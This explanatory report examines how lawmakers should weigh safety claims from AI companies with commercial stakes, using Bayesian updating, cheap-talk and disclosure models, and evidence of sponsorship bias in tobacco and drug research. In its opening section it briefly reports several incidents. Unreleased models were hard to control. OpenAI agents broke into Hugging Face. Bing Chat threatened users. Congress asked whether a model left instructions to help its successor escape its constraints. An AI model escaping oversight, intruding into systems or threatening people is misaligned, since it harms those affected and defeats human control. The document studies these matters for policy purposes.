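# How policymakers should weigh safety testimony from AI companies with commercial stakes

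## Why do lawmakers depend on AI companies for safety information?

Legislators and agencies that write rules for artificial intelligence get much of their evidence about its dangers from the companies that build it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others train the frontier models, which are the most capable general AI models at a given time. Their executives and researchers testify at hearings, answer letters from committees and brief officials in private. They are interested witnesses, meaning that they give evidence to policymakers and gain or lose from the resulting decisions. Most of their evidence is safety claims, or statements about how dangerous or safe an AI system is, including how it could be used in attacks and how well it is protected from theft.

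Lawmakers could do without such witnesses if they could find the facts elsewhere. For the most part they can't.

### What the companies know

Lawmakers depend on AI companies for safety information because the companies know much more about their systems than lawmakers do, a gap economists call information asymmetry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research for policymakers, developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. They keep much of this private, sometimes for good reasons such as security, but secrecy can also hide bad practice. Outsiders can't close the gap by building a comparable system, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

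The information gap is widest for models that the companies have not released. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than any they sell, and that these were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. The public has not seen those tests, though it has seen some of the models' output, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician produced with an unreleased version of Claude.

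Anyone can test a model once it is on the market. According to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*, government investigators prompted the four most-used AI platforms and got a proposal for a terrorist attack on the United States from each. Outsiders can't test a model that runs only inside a company, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says information about such models comes out "only when companies choose to disclose."

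Lawmakers also depend largely on AI companies for information about accidents. Mills's *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September 2026. A few incidents become public because they affect someone outside the company, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Others get no public explanation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, the Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on it.

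Weaknesses in a company's own defenses are harder still to see, sometimes even for the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites an exercise in which Anthropic let David Rein of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spend three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. This access allowed him to find several new vulnerabilities.

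Disclosure rules have narrowed the information gap a little. California's SB 53 makes developers assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and submit quarterly summaries, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks them to describe how they use each model. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies which facts about internal use developers must disclose. They would like to know, for instance, how long models work without human steering, and what share of the changes to a company's training process a human expert reviews. They also list reasons a company might not want to answer. Competitors could learn its research strategy, attackers could learn how to evade its safeguards, and regulators could step in if they learned how little supervision its models get. A government can address the first two worries by keeping the information confidential.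 It can do little about the third, because regulators should step in if the supervision is poor.

There are also things the companies don't know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers cannot reliably explain why a model produces a given output, and that tests before release are a poor guide to behavior in use. So a company is an authority on what its tests found and what recently went wrong, but it is guessing about how its next model will affect the world, though with better data than anyone else has. The same report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules based on thin evidence may be useless or harmful, while waiting for solid evidence leaves the public exposed. Companies hold much of the evidence that would shorten the wait.

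### How the information reaches policymakers

The channels differ in what happens to a witness who misleads, and in who else gets to hear.

Hearings are the best-known way for lawmakers to get safety information from AI companies. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Face Tough Questions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that New York City lawmakers questioned the three companies on October 5, 2026, while former AI researchers warned that the technology could outpace human control. Some witnesses at hearings speak under oath and risk a perjury charge if they knowingly lie. House Democrats wanted the chief executives of AI companies to testify under oath in August 2026, but only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could require it, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). Even then, an oath only makes false answers punishable, which doesn't help when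 lawmakers don't think to ask a question.

People speak less precisely in less formal meetings. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a roundtable that a House subcommittee held with AI executives and academics in April 2026. Representative Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel felt that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction." The question was so broad that panelists could only answer with an opinion. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said, "I don't think it's going to kill us."

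Written questions allow more precision. The House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 of them, including one that asked whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. Because that question is about an event, the company's records should settle it. Written comments to agencies also give critics a text to scrutinize. They are an important route for evidence, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) is entirely about them.

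Private briefings leave much less of a record. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to brief the Trump administration and members of Congress on the company's next models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). Altman and Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, were also due to meet Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*, 2026). The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) reported that the talks with lawmakers covered the new models, the recent security breach and regulation.

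When the White House and AI companies work on safety in private, Congress can end up knowing less than the executive branch, which itself knows less than the companies. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes the two working out safety measures in secret that August, while lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy and companies pitched ideas that would preserve their federal contracts. The administration finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models the same month but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There is a case for privacy, because a full description of a security hole also shows how to exploit it, but the talks include nobody with contrary evidence.

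Finally, companies publish proposals and essays that reach lawmakers without a committee asking for them. Altman put out a blueprint for AI regulation in April 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written an essay on pacing the development of frontier models. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that US senators called for AI rules in September after public warnings from Anthropic researchers, and that OpenAI said it too wanted mandatory national requirements. Anyone can read and reply to an essay, unlike a briefing, but the author still chooses the subject and takes no questions.

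### Four kinds of claim

Whatever channel a company uses to talk to policymakers about safety, it usually makes one of four claims, and it could both gain and lose from each.

| The company's claim | What it may gain | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Our own product is dangerous | A name for candor; publicity for the product's power; rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet | Sales, freedom to release the product, investors' confidence |
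| Our product is safe | Customers, government contracts, lighter rules | Trust, and perhaps lawsuits, if an incident proves it wrong |
| A rival is dangerous | Restrictions on the rival; favor with the government | Its own freedom, if the restrictions apply to everyone; closer scrutiny of its own record |
| A proposed rule would cost too much | Lower costs and faster releases | Public goodwill; a barrier that would have kept competitors out |

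The fourth claim is about a rule, but it also includes a judgment about danger, because whether the rule costs too much depends on how much harm it would prevent.

Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in the spring of 2026 shows how mixed a company's commercial stakes can be. Anthropic said the model was so good at breaking into computer systems that only selected customers could use it. This restriction cost the company sales, but the announcement also showed every bank and government agency that Anthropic had the most powerful hacking tool. Several members at the April roundtable were openly worried by the announcement. Observers could see it as either a sacrifice or an advertisement.

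AI companies also don't all want the same thing. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that OpenAI was the most supportive of talks on AI legislation in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic sided with Democrats and safety groups who feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. Legislators therefore have to ask what each company stands to gain from a particular claim, not just what the industry as a whole stands to gain.

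### How a safety rule can serve the companies it binds

A company can profit from regulation of its own business. Economists have for decades explained this as regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Ernesto Dal Bó's review of the subject, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), defines capture broadly as special interests affecting any kind of state intervention, and narrowly as regulated monopolies manipulating the agencies meant to control them. AI meets all three conditions that, according to *Law Proofing the Future*, make capture more likely: fast-moving technology, concentrated resources and an industry that knows more than its regulators.

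In his classic paper *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry can ask the state for subsidies, control over the entry of new firms, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler thought an industry would prefer control over entry to a subsidy, because a subsidy would attract many new firms to share it. He wrote that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

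Stigler also tested the idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. As the theory predicts, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where long rail hauls made trucks less of a threat to railroads. But limits were also looser where roads were better, as one would expect if states simply wanted to protect their highways. This last effect was clear for four-wheel trucks but weak for six-wheel ones. Stigler's data therefore suggest that both private interests and a public purpose may have shaped the limits.

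Stigler's thesis is too strong. A critique in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's five weaknesses, and Stigler himself granted exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey. The article also never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Sam Peltzman's milder version, summarized in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), is more useful for AI. It holds that a rule can do good on balance and still favor large firms. For example, proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe is expensive, and an established company can afford it far more easily than a small one.

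*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when a large firm can profit from seeking rules that burden its competitors more than itself. When smaller firms' costs go up, they cut output, and the market price rises. The large firm gains if, at its existing level of output, the price rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose a testing rule adds $1 to a large firm's cost per unit, and the burden on small firms pushes the price up by $3. The large firm earns $2 more on every unit it was already selling, without any rival having to go out of business.

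A company's willingness to bear a rule's costs is weak evidence that it is acting in the public interest, because a rule can raise the costs of the company that proposes it and still increase its profits. The rule may still be a good one. Salop and Scheffman's *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986) shows that the combined effect on consumers and producers can be positive or negative, and that calculation leaves out any benefit to safety.

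Such a rule has the best political chance when someone else makes the moral argument for it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle recalls reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s and finding, to his surprise, that industry representatives sometimes feared the costly rules would go away. He named his explanation after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws out of moral conviction, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut down their legal competition.

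People who fear an AI catastrophe and companies that would gain from strict licensing can want the same bill. Similarly, a sincere believer in innovation and a company that wants to avoid testing costs can oppose the same bill. Yandle's two groups are different people, but an AI company may employ both researchers who are truly frightened by its models and executives who see a commercial advantage in voicing that fear, and one person may sometimes be both.

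### Two errors

Even without corruption, lawmakers can go wrong by believing a claim because the speaker is an expert. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, observes that regulators find it hard not to defer to firms that know so much more than they do. In *AI titans influencing regulation* (2026), Chalfant quotes Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security as saying that governments often "don't know what questions to ask." If so, they will also have trouble noticing when an expert witness leaves out relevant facts.

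It is also a mistake to reject a claim because the speaker profits from it. Even Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, who argued in the same debate that AI companies should be regulated but should not write the regulations, wanted the government to collect as much information from them as possible. Casper and colleagues found that an article calling for "evidence-based AI policy" did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors, one of whom was Meta's vice president of AI research. Readers should have been told about those ties, but the ties don't affect whether the article's thesis, that drastic policies need strong evidence, is sound.

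A company's commercial motive gives policymakers a reason to check its safety claims, and some idea of which facts it would rather leave out, but it does not make those claims false. A company may profit from saying that its model is dangerous and also from saying that the same model is safe, and those two statements cannot both be false.

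## What can be learned from a witness who has a stake?

A statement is good evidence when the witness probably would not have made it if it were false. A commercial stake matters because it can make a false statement more likely. Policymakers can partly calculate how heavily to discount such a witness.

### How far should a statement move belief?

Suppose a committee thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI model is dangerous. A witness who profits from alarm, perhaps by selling protection against such models, then testifies that it is. This witness would call the model dangerous 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were safe. In 100 such cases, the witness would correctly warn about 18 of the 20 dangerous models and wrongly warn about 48 of the 80 safe ones. Since only 18 of the 66 warnings would be true, the committee should raise its estimate slightly, from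 20% to about 27%.

A warning is much stronger evidence when the person giving it stands to lose by it. Suppose a developer plans to launch a model next month but says that the model is dangerous. This is a statement against interest, a claim that harms the speaker if others believe it. Suppose also that a developer admits a real danger 70% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time. If 20 of 100 models are dangerous, there will be 14 true warnings and 4 false ones, so a warning should raise the committee's belief that the model is dangerous to 78%.

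Both results come from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence. The rule is simplest in odds, the form that *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) uses. The odds after hearing a statement equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the statement is if it is true than if it is false. The committee starts at odds of 1 to 4. The alarmist's ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, and the developer's is 70/5, or 14.

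The developer in this example is less likely than the alarmist to warn of a real danger. Its warning counts for more only because its false alarm rate is 5%, and nobody can look that number up. If the developer had a hidden use for a scare, such as publicity for the model's power, and so raised a false alarm 35% of the time, the ratio would be 2 and belief would rise only to 33%. When people argue about whether a company is speaking against its interest, they are mostly arguing about its false alarm rate.

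The alarmist can also be informative by saying that the model is safe. That happens in 2 of the 20 dangerous cases and 32 of the 80 safe ones, so belief that the model is dangerous should fall from 20% to 6%. The two possible beliefs, 27% and 6%, average to the original 20% when weighted by how often each comes up. Kartik and colleagues describe this as a fundamental property of Bayesian updating, and committees can use it to check themselves. If members can predict that a company's testimony will leave them more worried, they aren't discounting it enough.

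### Why a biased witness is vague

The percentages above are fixed, but a real witness considers the committee's skepticism when deciding what to say. *Strategic Information Transmission*, by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), models this situation for cheap talk, meaning statements that a speaker can make without expense or penalty and that nobody can check.

In the standard version, danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the witness knows the number. The witness sends the committee a message, and the committee then chooses how strict to make the rules, on the same scale. The committee wants strictness to match the danger, and its loss is the square of the gap. The witness wants strictness to exceed the danger by a fixed amount b, the witness's bias, and its loss is the square of the gap between the chosen strictness and that higher target. Both sides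 know b.

A witness in this setting can't credibly report an exact figure. If the committee took every figure at face value, a witness with a bias of 0.05 who knew that the danger was 0.40 would report 0.45. If the committee saw through this and subtracted 0.05, the witness would report 0.50, and so on. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, the witness in effect divides the scale into ranges and reveals only which one contains the truth. Using ranges keeps the witness honest because it rules out small exaggerations. The witness could exaggerate only by claiming the next range up, which would make the rules stricter than even the witness wants.

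The committee responds to each message with the midpoint of its range. When the danger lies exactly on the border between two ranges, the witness must be indifferent between the two messages, so the witness's target must be halfway between the two midpoints. Each range must therefore be 4b wider than the one below it. N ranges fit on the scale only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, and the largest N that meets this condition is the number of messages the committee can tell apart.

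With b = 0.05, three ranges are possible because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 is 0.6, which is below 1. Four are not, because 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 is 1.2. The ranges divide at 0.133 and 0.467, so the witness can say "low", "medium" or "high", and the committee sets strictness at 0.067, 0.30 or 0.733. If the true danger is 0.10, the witness prefers a strictness of 0.15. The witness does better by honestly saying "low", because 0.067 is closer to 0.15 than the 0.30 that would follow from saying "medium".

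The table applies the formulas given in *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) to four levels of bias. The last column compares the committee's expected loss with its expected loss if it heard nothing.

| Bias (b) | Messages the committee can tell apart | Width of lowest range | Width of highest range | Reduction in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.263 | 96% |
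| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 | 0.533 | 81% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 58% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Testimony from a mildly biased witness is still very useful to the committee. With a bias of 0.05, the witness can send only three distinct messages, yet these remove four-fifths of the loss the committee would suffer by deciding without testimony.

The ranges also show that an alarmist is most precise when reporting little danger. At b = 0.05, "low" narrows the danger to 13% of the scale, while "high" covers more than half of it. The pattern reverses for a witness who wants laxer rules than the danger warrants, whose most precise message is an admission that the danger is severe. This fits the Bayes example, where the committee learned most from what the witness would rather not have said.

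At b = 0.25 the witness conveys nothing, because a split into two ranges would leave the lower one with no width. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) gives the same threshold, above which testimony leaves the committee's beliefs unchanged. A company that would fight any rule, however great the danger, also conveys nothing, because it would say the same thing in every case.

The theory also doesn't guarantee that a mildly biased witness will be informative. If a committee ignores all industry testimony, witnesses have no reason to put information into it, and ignoring it becomes reasonable. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes two results that suggest this outcome may not survive small changes to the model. Kartik adds a penalty for lying and finds that only the most informative equilibria remain as the penalty shrinks toward zero. Chen finds that a small share of honest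 witnesses and naive listeners has a similar effect.

People in laboratory versions of the game also reveal more than purely strategic players would, according to Hasani Balyani and colleagues, though they reveal less as their interests diverge from the listener's. When the researchers had language models play the witness, the models mostly reported the true number plus their own bias, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it to get the true number. It would be rash to expect a chief executive who has rehearsed with lawyers to do the same.

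### What silence reveals

Companies also hold evidence that a committee could check, such as test logs and incident records. A witness can withhold this kind of evidence, known as verifiable disclosure, but can't fake it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a theory of verifiable disclosure in 1981, and in the pure form of the theory, withholding evidence doesn't work.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the argument step by step. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose every developer has run the same safety test, on which all scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely, and may publish its score or keep it private. If nobody published, the committee would assume that each developer had the average score, 50, so developers with scores above 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, then those above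 12.5, and so on. Economists call this unraveling. In the end, only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing, so the committee can treat silence as an admission of that score.

Companies do keep things private. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts such as earnings forecasts even when releasing them wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings. Dye's explanation was that outsiders don't know whether a manager has the information, and a manager who lacks it can't prove that.

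In the testing example, suppose each developer has a 50% chance of having run no test. Developers with poor scores can then stay silent and pass as untested. In equilibrium, every developer with a score below about 41 stays silent, and the committee rates a silent developer at 41, the average for the untested developers and the silent low scorers together. Even if the chance of having run no test is only 10%, developers with scores below 24 can still pass as untested.

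A committee that asks about unreleased AI models is in a similar position. If members don't know whether a company has tested a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, they can't conclude much from the company's silence. Asking whether the test exists is useful because a yes rules out the innocent explanation for that silence, which is that the company has no result to report.

Unraveling can also fail when disclosure is harmful, as with security holes, or when a company doesn't know what its audience wants to hear. *Silence is Safest* deals with the second case. The testing example assumed that everyone prefers a high score, but a high score on a test of hacking ability may frighten a regulator and attract a customer. A company that speaks to both may prefer to say nothing.

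A document can also look like verifiable disclosure without being verifiable. Lyu and Suen (2024) point out in *Information Design in Cheap Talk* that research conclusions are in effect cheap talk if the audience can't access the data or won't take the time to check whether the conclusions follow from it. A company's forty-page summary of its internal tests is cheap talk in this sense until someone outside the company can see the tests.

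### Choosing what to find out

A witness who can't lie or stay silent can still steer a committee by choosing what to investigate. Suppose a regulator will approve a model only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe, and the chance before testing is 30%. With a perfect test, the developer would win approval 30% of the time. It does better with a lenient test that passes every safe model and three in seven unsafe ones. Out of 100 models, 30 safe and 30 unsafe ones would pass. A model that passes is then 50% likely to be safe, so the regulator approves it, and the developer wins approval 60% of the time.

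In this example the regulator knows how lenient the test is and hears the true result, yet the test doesn't improve its decisions overall. The regulator decides correctly on about 70 models in 100, the same as if it had refused them all. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, after a 2011 paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow.

*Transparency and Policymaking with Endogenous Information Provision* (Li, 2024) models a lobbyist trying to persuade a politician who wants to look competent as well as make the right choice. A competent politician sometimes knows better than the lobbyist, so going against the lobbyist's known wishes makes a politician look competent. This makes the politician harder to persuade, so the lobbyist has to offer a more informative test. If the public doesn't know what the lobbyist wants, a less informative test may be enough.

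Things can be worse when the company also investigates in private. Escudé's *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (2024) studies a witness who secretly chooses what to learn and can prove at least some good news. The listener reads every message in the least favorable way, and the witness ends up revealing everything the investigation found. The witness can still influence the listener only by remaining "selectively ignorant," as Escudé puts it. Pei's *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015) similarly changes Crawford and Sobel's model so that the witness must pay to learn anything, and gives lobbyists who study regulation as an example.

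Escudé also finds that the listener does best when the witness can prove that the good outcome is certain but can't prove anything weaker. Because partial reassurance gains the witness nothing, the witness investigates fully and reveals the result. This arrangement would be hard to copy for AI, because no one can yet prove that a frontier model is certain to be safe. A regulator could still use part of the idea by giving no credit for tests that are easy to pass.

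### When a second witness helps

Committees rarely hear from only one witness, and when evidence can be verified, there is a good argument for inviting opponents. Suppose two companies hold the same documents, and one gains from strict rules while the other gains from lax ones. Whenever the committee believes something the documents don't support, one of the companies has a reason to produce the document that corrects it. Unraveling requires a committee to draw sophisticated conclusions from silence, but here it only has to read what the two sides hand over. Opponents also have a reason to look for evidence, because each benefits from whatever helps its own side. Kartik and colleagues list Milgrom and Roberts (1986) and Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) among the formal studies that support competition between witnesses on the grounds that it helps the listener or at least does no harm.

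Cross-checking can sometimes work even with cheap talk. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) summarizes two results by Krishna and Morgan about perfectly informed experts. There is an equilibrium in which the experts tell the truth if they send their messages at the same time, but not if they speak one after the other. Written answers that each witness prepares alone are closer to the first case, while a panel of witnesses who testify in turn resembles the second.

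Atakan and colleagues study experts with identical preferences, and so the same bias. Such experts may still report truthfully if they have examined the same evidence. If their reports contradict each other, one of them must have lied, and the committee can respond with a decision that both dislike, even without knowing who lied. In the simple model with squared losses, two experts with the same bias can reveal everything they know.

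That result depends on the experts having the same evidence and no agreed story, and AI companies don't fit these conditions well. Anthropic and OpenAI don't see each other's internal tests, so neither can contradict the other on the claims that matter most. Atakan and colleagues note that cross-checking can't detect misleading advice if the experts' information is unrelated. Companies with a common interest can also agree beforehand on what to say.

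A shared bias is a simpler problem when the evidence is documents. If a fact would hurt the whole industry, no company has a reason to produce it, and a fifth industry witness will leave it out just as the first four did. In the Bayes example, repetition also adds little when the witnesses share a source. If three alarmists had each judged the model independently, their warnings would raise the committee's belief to 27%, then 36%, then 46%. If all three had read the same briefing, the last two warnings should leave belief at 27%.

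Hearing from witnesses with opposing interests has limits too. Lu (2017) finds that when witnesses observe the truth imperfectly, even several of them won't reveal everything, and that a listener does well to consult people with small and opposite biases. Committees often pair an industry champion with a fierce critic instead. If each would give the same testimony whatever the facts, the committee learns nothing from either unless they bring documents.

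An additional witness can even leave the committee worse off. Producing evidence takes time and money, and Kartik and colleagues show that this leads each witness to disclose less if another is also likely to inform the committee. This loss can outweigh what the additional witness contributes, even if that witness has the opposite bias. When concealment costs money instead, each witness discloses more if another is likely to inform the committee, so an additional witness always helps. Their example of such a cost is the $70 million fine that US regulators imposed on Honda in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. A reporting duty with real penalties therefore also makes it more useful to hear several witnesses.

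If testimony is cheap talk, a committee that builds up its own expertise to avoid these difficulties may learn less from witnesses. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gave the listener in Crawford and Sobel's model an independent source of information and found that the expert's messages might become less informative as a result. Kartik and colleagues show that when witnesses lose something by falsifying evidence, good outside information leads them to reveal more, because the truth is likely to come out anyway and falsification is less worthwhile. A committee therefore gets more from its own experts if witnesses also stand to lose something by misleading it.

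### Costly acts, penalties and trust

A company can also support a claim with a costly signal, which is an action that would be too expensive for someone who did not believe the claim. A large expense alone does not make an action a costly signal.

Suppose holding back a new model costs a developer $300 million in sales. A developer that believes the model is dangerous expects a release to cost it $500 million in lawsuits and lost customers, so it holds the model back. A developer that believes the model is safe expects only $50 million in such losses. Holding back might also earn it $200 million through a reputation for caution, but the combined $250 million is less than the lost sales, so it releases the model. A committee that sees a developer hold back can then infer that the developer believes the model is dangerous. But if a reputation for caution were worth $300 million, both developers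 would hold back, and the committee would learn nothing about their beliefs, even though each gave up just as much in sales. How much an AI company's actual sacrifice reveals about its beliefs therefore depends on what the company gained by making it.

Penalties for lying work in a similar way, by giving witnesses a reason to prefer true statements to false ones. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) covers the middle ground between cheap talk, where lies carry no penalty, and verifiable disclosure, where lies are impossible. Testimony under oath falls in this middle ground. The threat of a perjury charge discourages specific false statements about past events, but it does much less to discourage insincere forecasts, because it is hard to show that the witness didn't believe them.

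The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins combined several of these ideas in their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma*. They asked when someone unsure of a choice will follow the advice of a speaker who may be lying. In Lupia's summary (2004), a speaker under no outside pressure can persuade only a listener who thinks the speaker shares common interests with them and knows the subject. Three external forces can substitute for these qualities: a chance that someone will verify the statement, penalties for lying, and burdensome effort that the listener can observe.

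These conditions for persuasion can mislead, because they depend on whether the listener perceives the speaker as knowledgeable and as sharing the listener's interests. A listener who is mistaken about a speaker's interests will believe a falsehood as readily as a truth. A chief executive of an AI company easily passes for knowledgeable, but common interests are harder to establish, and a witness who describes the company's devotion to humanity is only adding more cheap talk. Lupia and McCubbins's external forces therefore matter a great deal for interested witnesses. A committee can do little to change a company's interests, but it can arrange for someone to check the testimony.

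### Where AI hearings depart from the models

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the committee knows exactly how biased the witness is. Members of a real committee often don't know even the direction of the bias, since a company can gain from blocking a rule or from passing it. Li notes that US disclosure rules cover lobbyists' identities and targets, but not which outcome they want. In 2019 the European Parliament adopted a register that requires lobbyists to state their policy preferences. Li's model supports such a rule, though Li also cites Li and Madarász's finding that a hidden bias can sometimes make cheap talk more precise.

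Doubt about motives also hurts honest witnesses. Blume and colleagues describe a version of the model, by Morgan and Stocken, in which the listener is unsure of the speaker's bias. An unbiased speaker can then convey the truth perfectly when the number is low, but not across the whole scale. Similarly, a committee may fully believe an unbiased AI researcher who reports little danger. But if the same researcher reports great danger, the committee can't tell that testimony from what someone who profits from alarm would say, so it has to discount both.

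The witness in the basic model also knows the truth, so a vague answer is always strategic. Companies at a hearing are partly guessing, so a vague answer may accurately describe what they know. Members who treat it as evasion may push the witness to be more precise than the company's knowledge supports.

Danger also has several dimensions. A model may be hard to steal but easy to misuse, and a company may be frank about one risk and evasive about another. Atakan and colleagues cite a result by Battaglini that a decision maker can learn about several dimensions at once by consulting different experts about different ones. A committee could ask each company mainly about the risks on which it has the least reason to mislead.

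Perhaps the most troublesome assumption in Crawford and Sobel's model is that the witness speaks only once. AI companies come back year after year, which ought to help. According to *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), if both sides are patient enough, repeated dealings can cut the listener's loss to about a fifth of what it would be without information, however large the bias. That is nearly as good as a single conversation with a witness whose bias is 0.05. But the improvement relies on punishments in later rounds, and a committee can only punish a false statement if it discovers the falsehood. With claims about catastrophe, it may never do so. If lawmakers act on a warning and no disaster follows, the rules may have prevented one, or the warning may have been a false alarm.

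The same difficulty affects the numbers in the Bayes example. To estimate how often a witness with a stake raises a false alarm or gives false comfort, a committee needs past cases in which the truth eventually came out. Older industries have many such cases, but AI has few so far.

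## What happened when interested experts advised governments in other fields?

In tobacco, medicine, aviation and the chemical industry, experts with a stake in the outcome gave advice, and the truth later became known. These cases show roughly how much a stake biases an expert's advice, and more clearly how it does so.

### How often the answer suits the sponsor

The most extreme figures come from research on passive smoking. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero checked 106 review articles for authors with ties to the tobacco industry. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 10 of the other 75. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review, the odds of a "harmless" verdict were 88 times as high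 for authors with industry ties. Because the sample was small, the true figure could be anywhere from 16 to 476, but even 16 would be a large difference.

Passive smoking does cause disease, so authors with industry ties wrongly concluded that it was harmless 94% of the time. Even if they would always have cleared a substance that really was harmless, they were at most 1.06 times (100/94) as likely to clear a harmless substance as a harmful one. By Bayes' rule, an official who thought harm was 50% likely should have lowered that estimate only to 48% after reading a "harmless" verdict from one of them. The same verdict from an author without ties could have lowered it to 12%.

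Drug research shows a much smaller effect. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies reported favorable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), so if 60 of 100 other studies reported favorable results, about 76 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also drew favorable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51).

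Lundh and colleagues had much less evidence on harm. Only four papers compared how often studies reported favorable results on side effects, and the pooled ratio of 1.37 had an interval from 0.64 to 2.93. That range is compatible with no bias, a large bias, or even sponsors being harder on their own products. The gap is unfortunate for AI policy because safety claims are mostly about harm.

Food research looks worse than drug research. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis by Lesser and colleagues of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favorable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study. None of the 16 intervention studies funded entirely by industry reported an unfavorable result, compared with 7 of the other 19.

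An innocent explanation for part of this is that companies may pay to test the products they have good reason to think will do well. To account for this, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same pairs of drugs under different funders. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of those, and in one of the three trials funded by others. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its own manufacturer was involved. Oostrom also confirmed that companies do test better drugs and choose weaker competitors, but the 49% already accounts for both.

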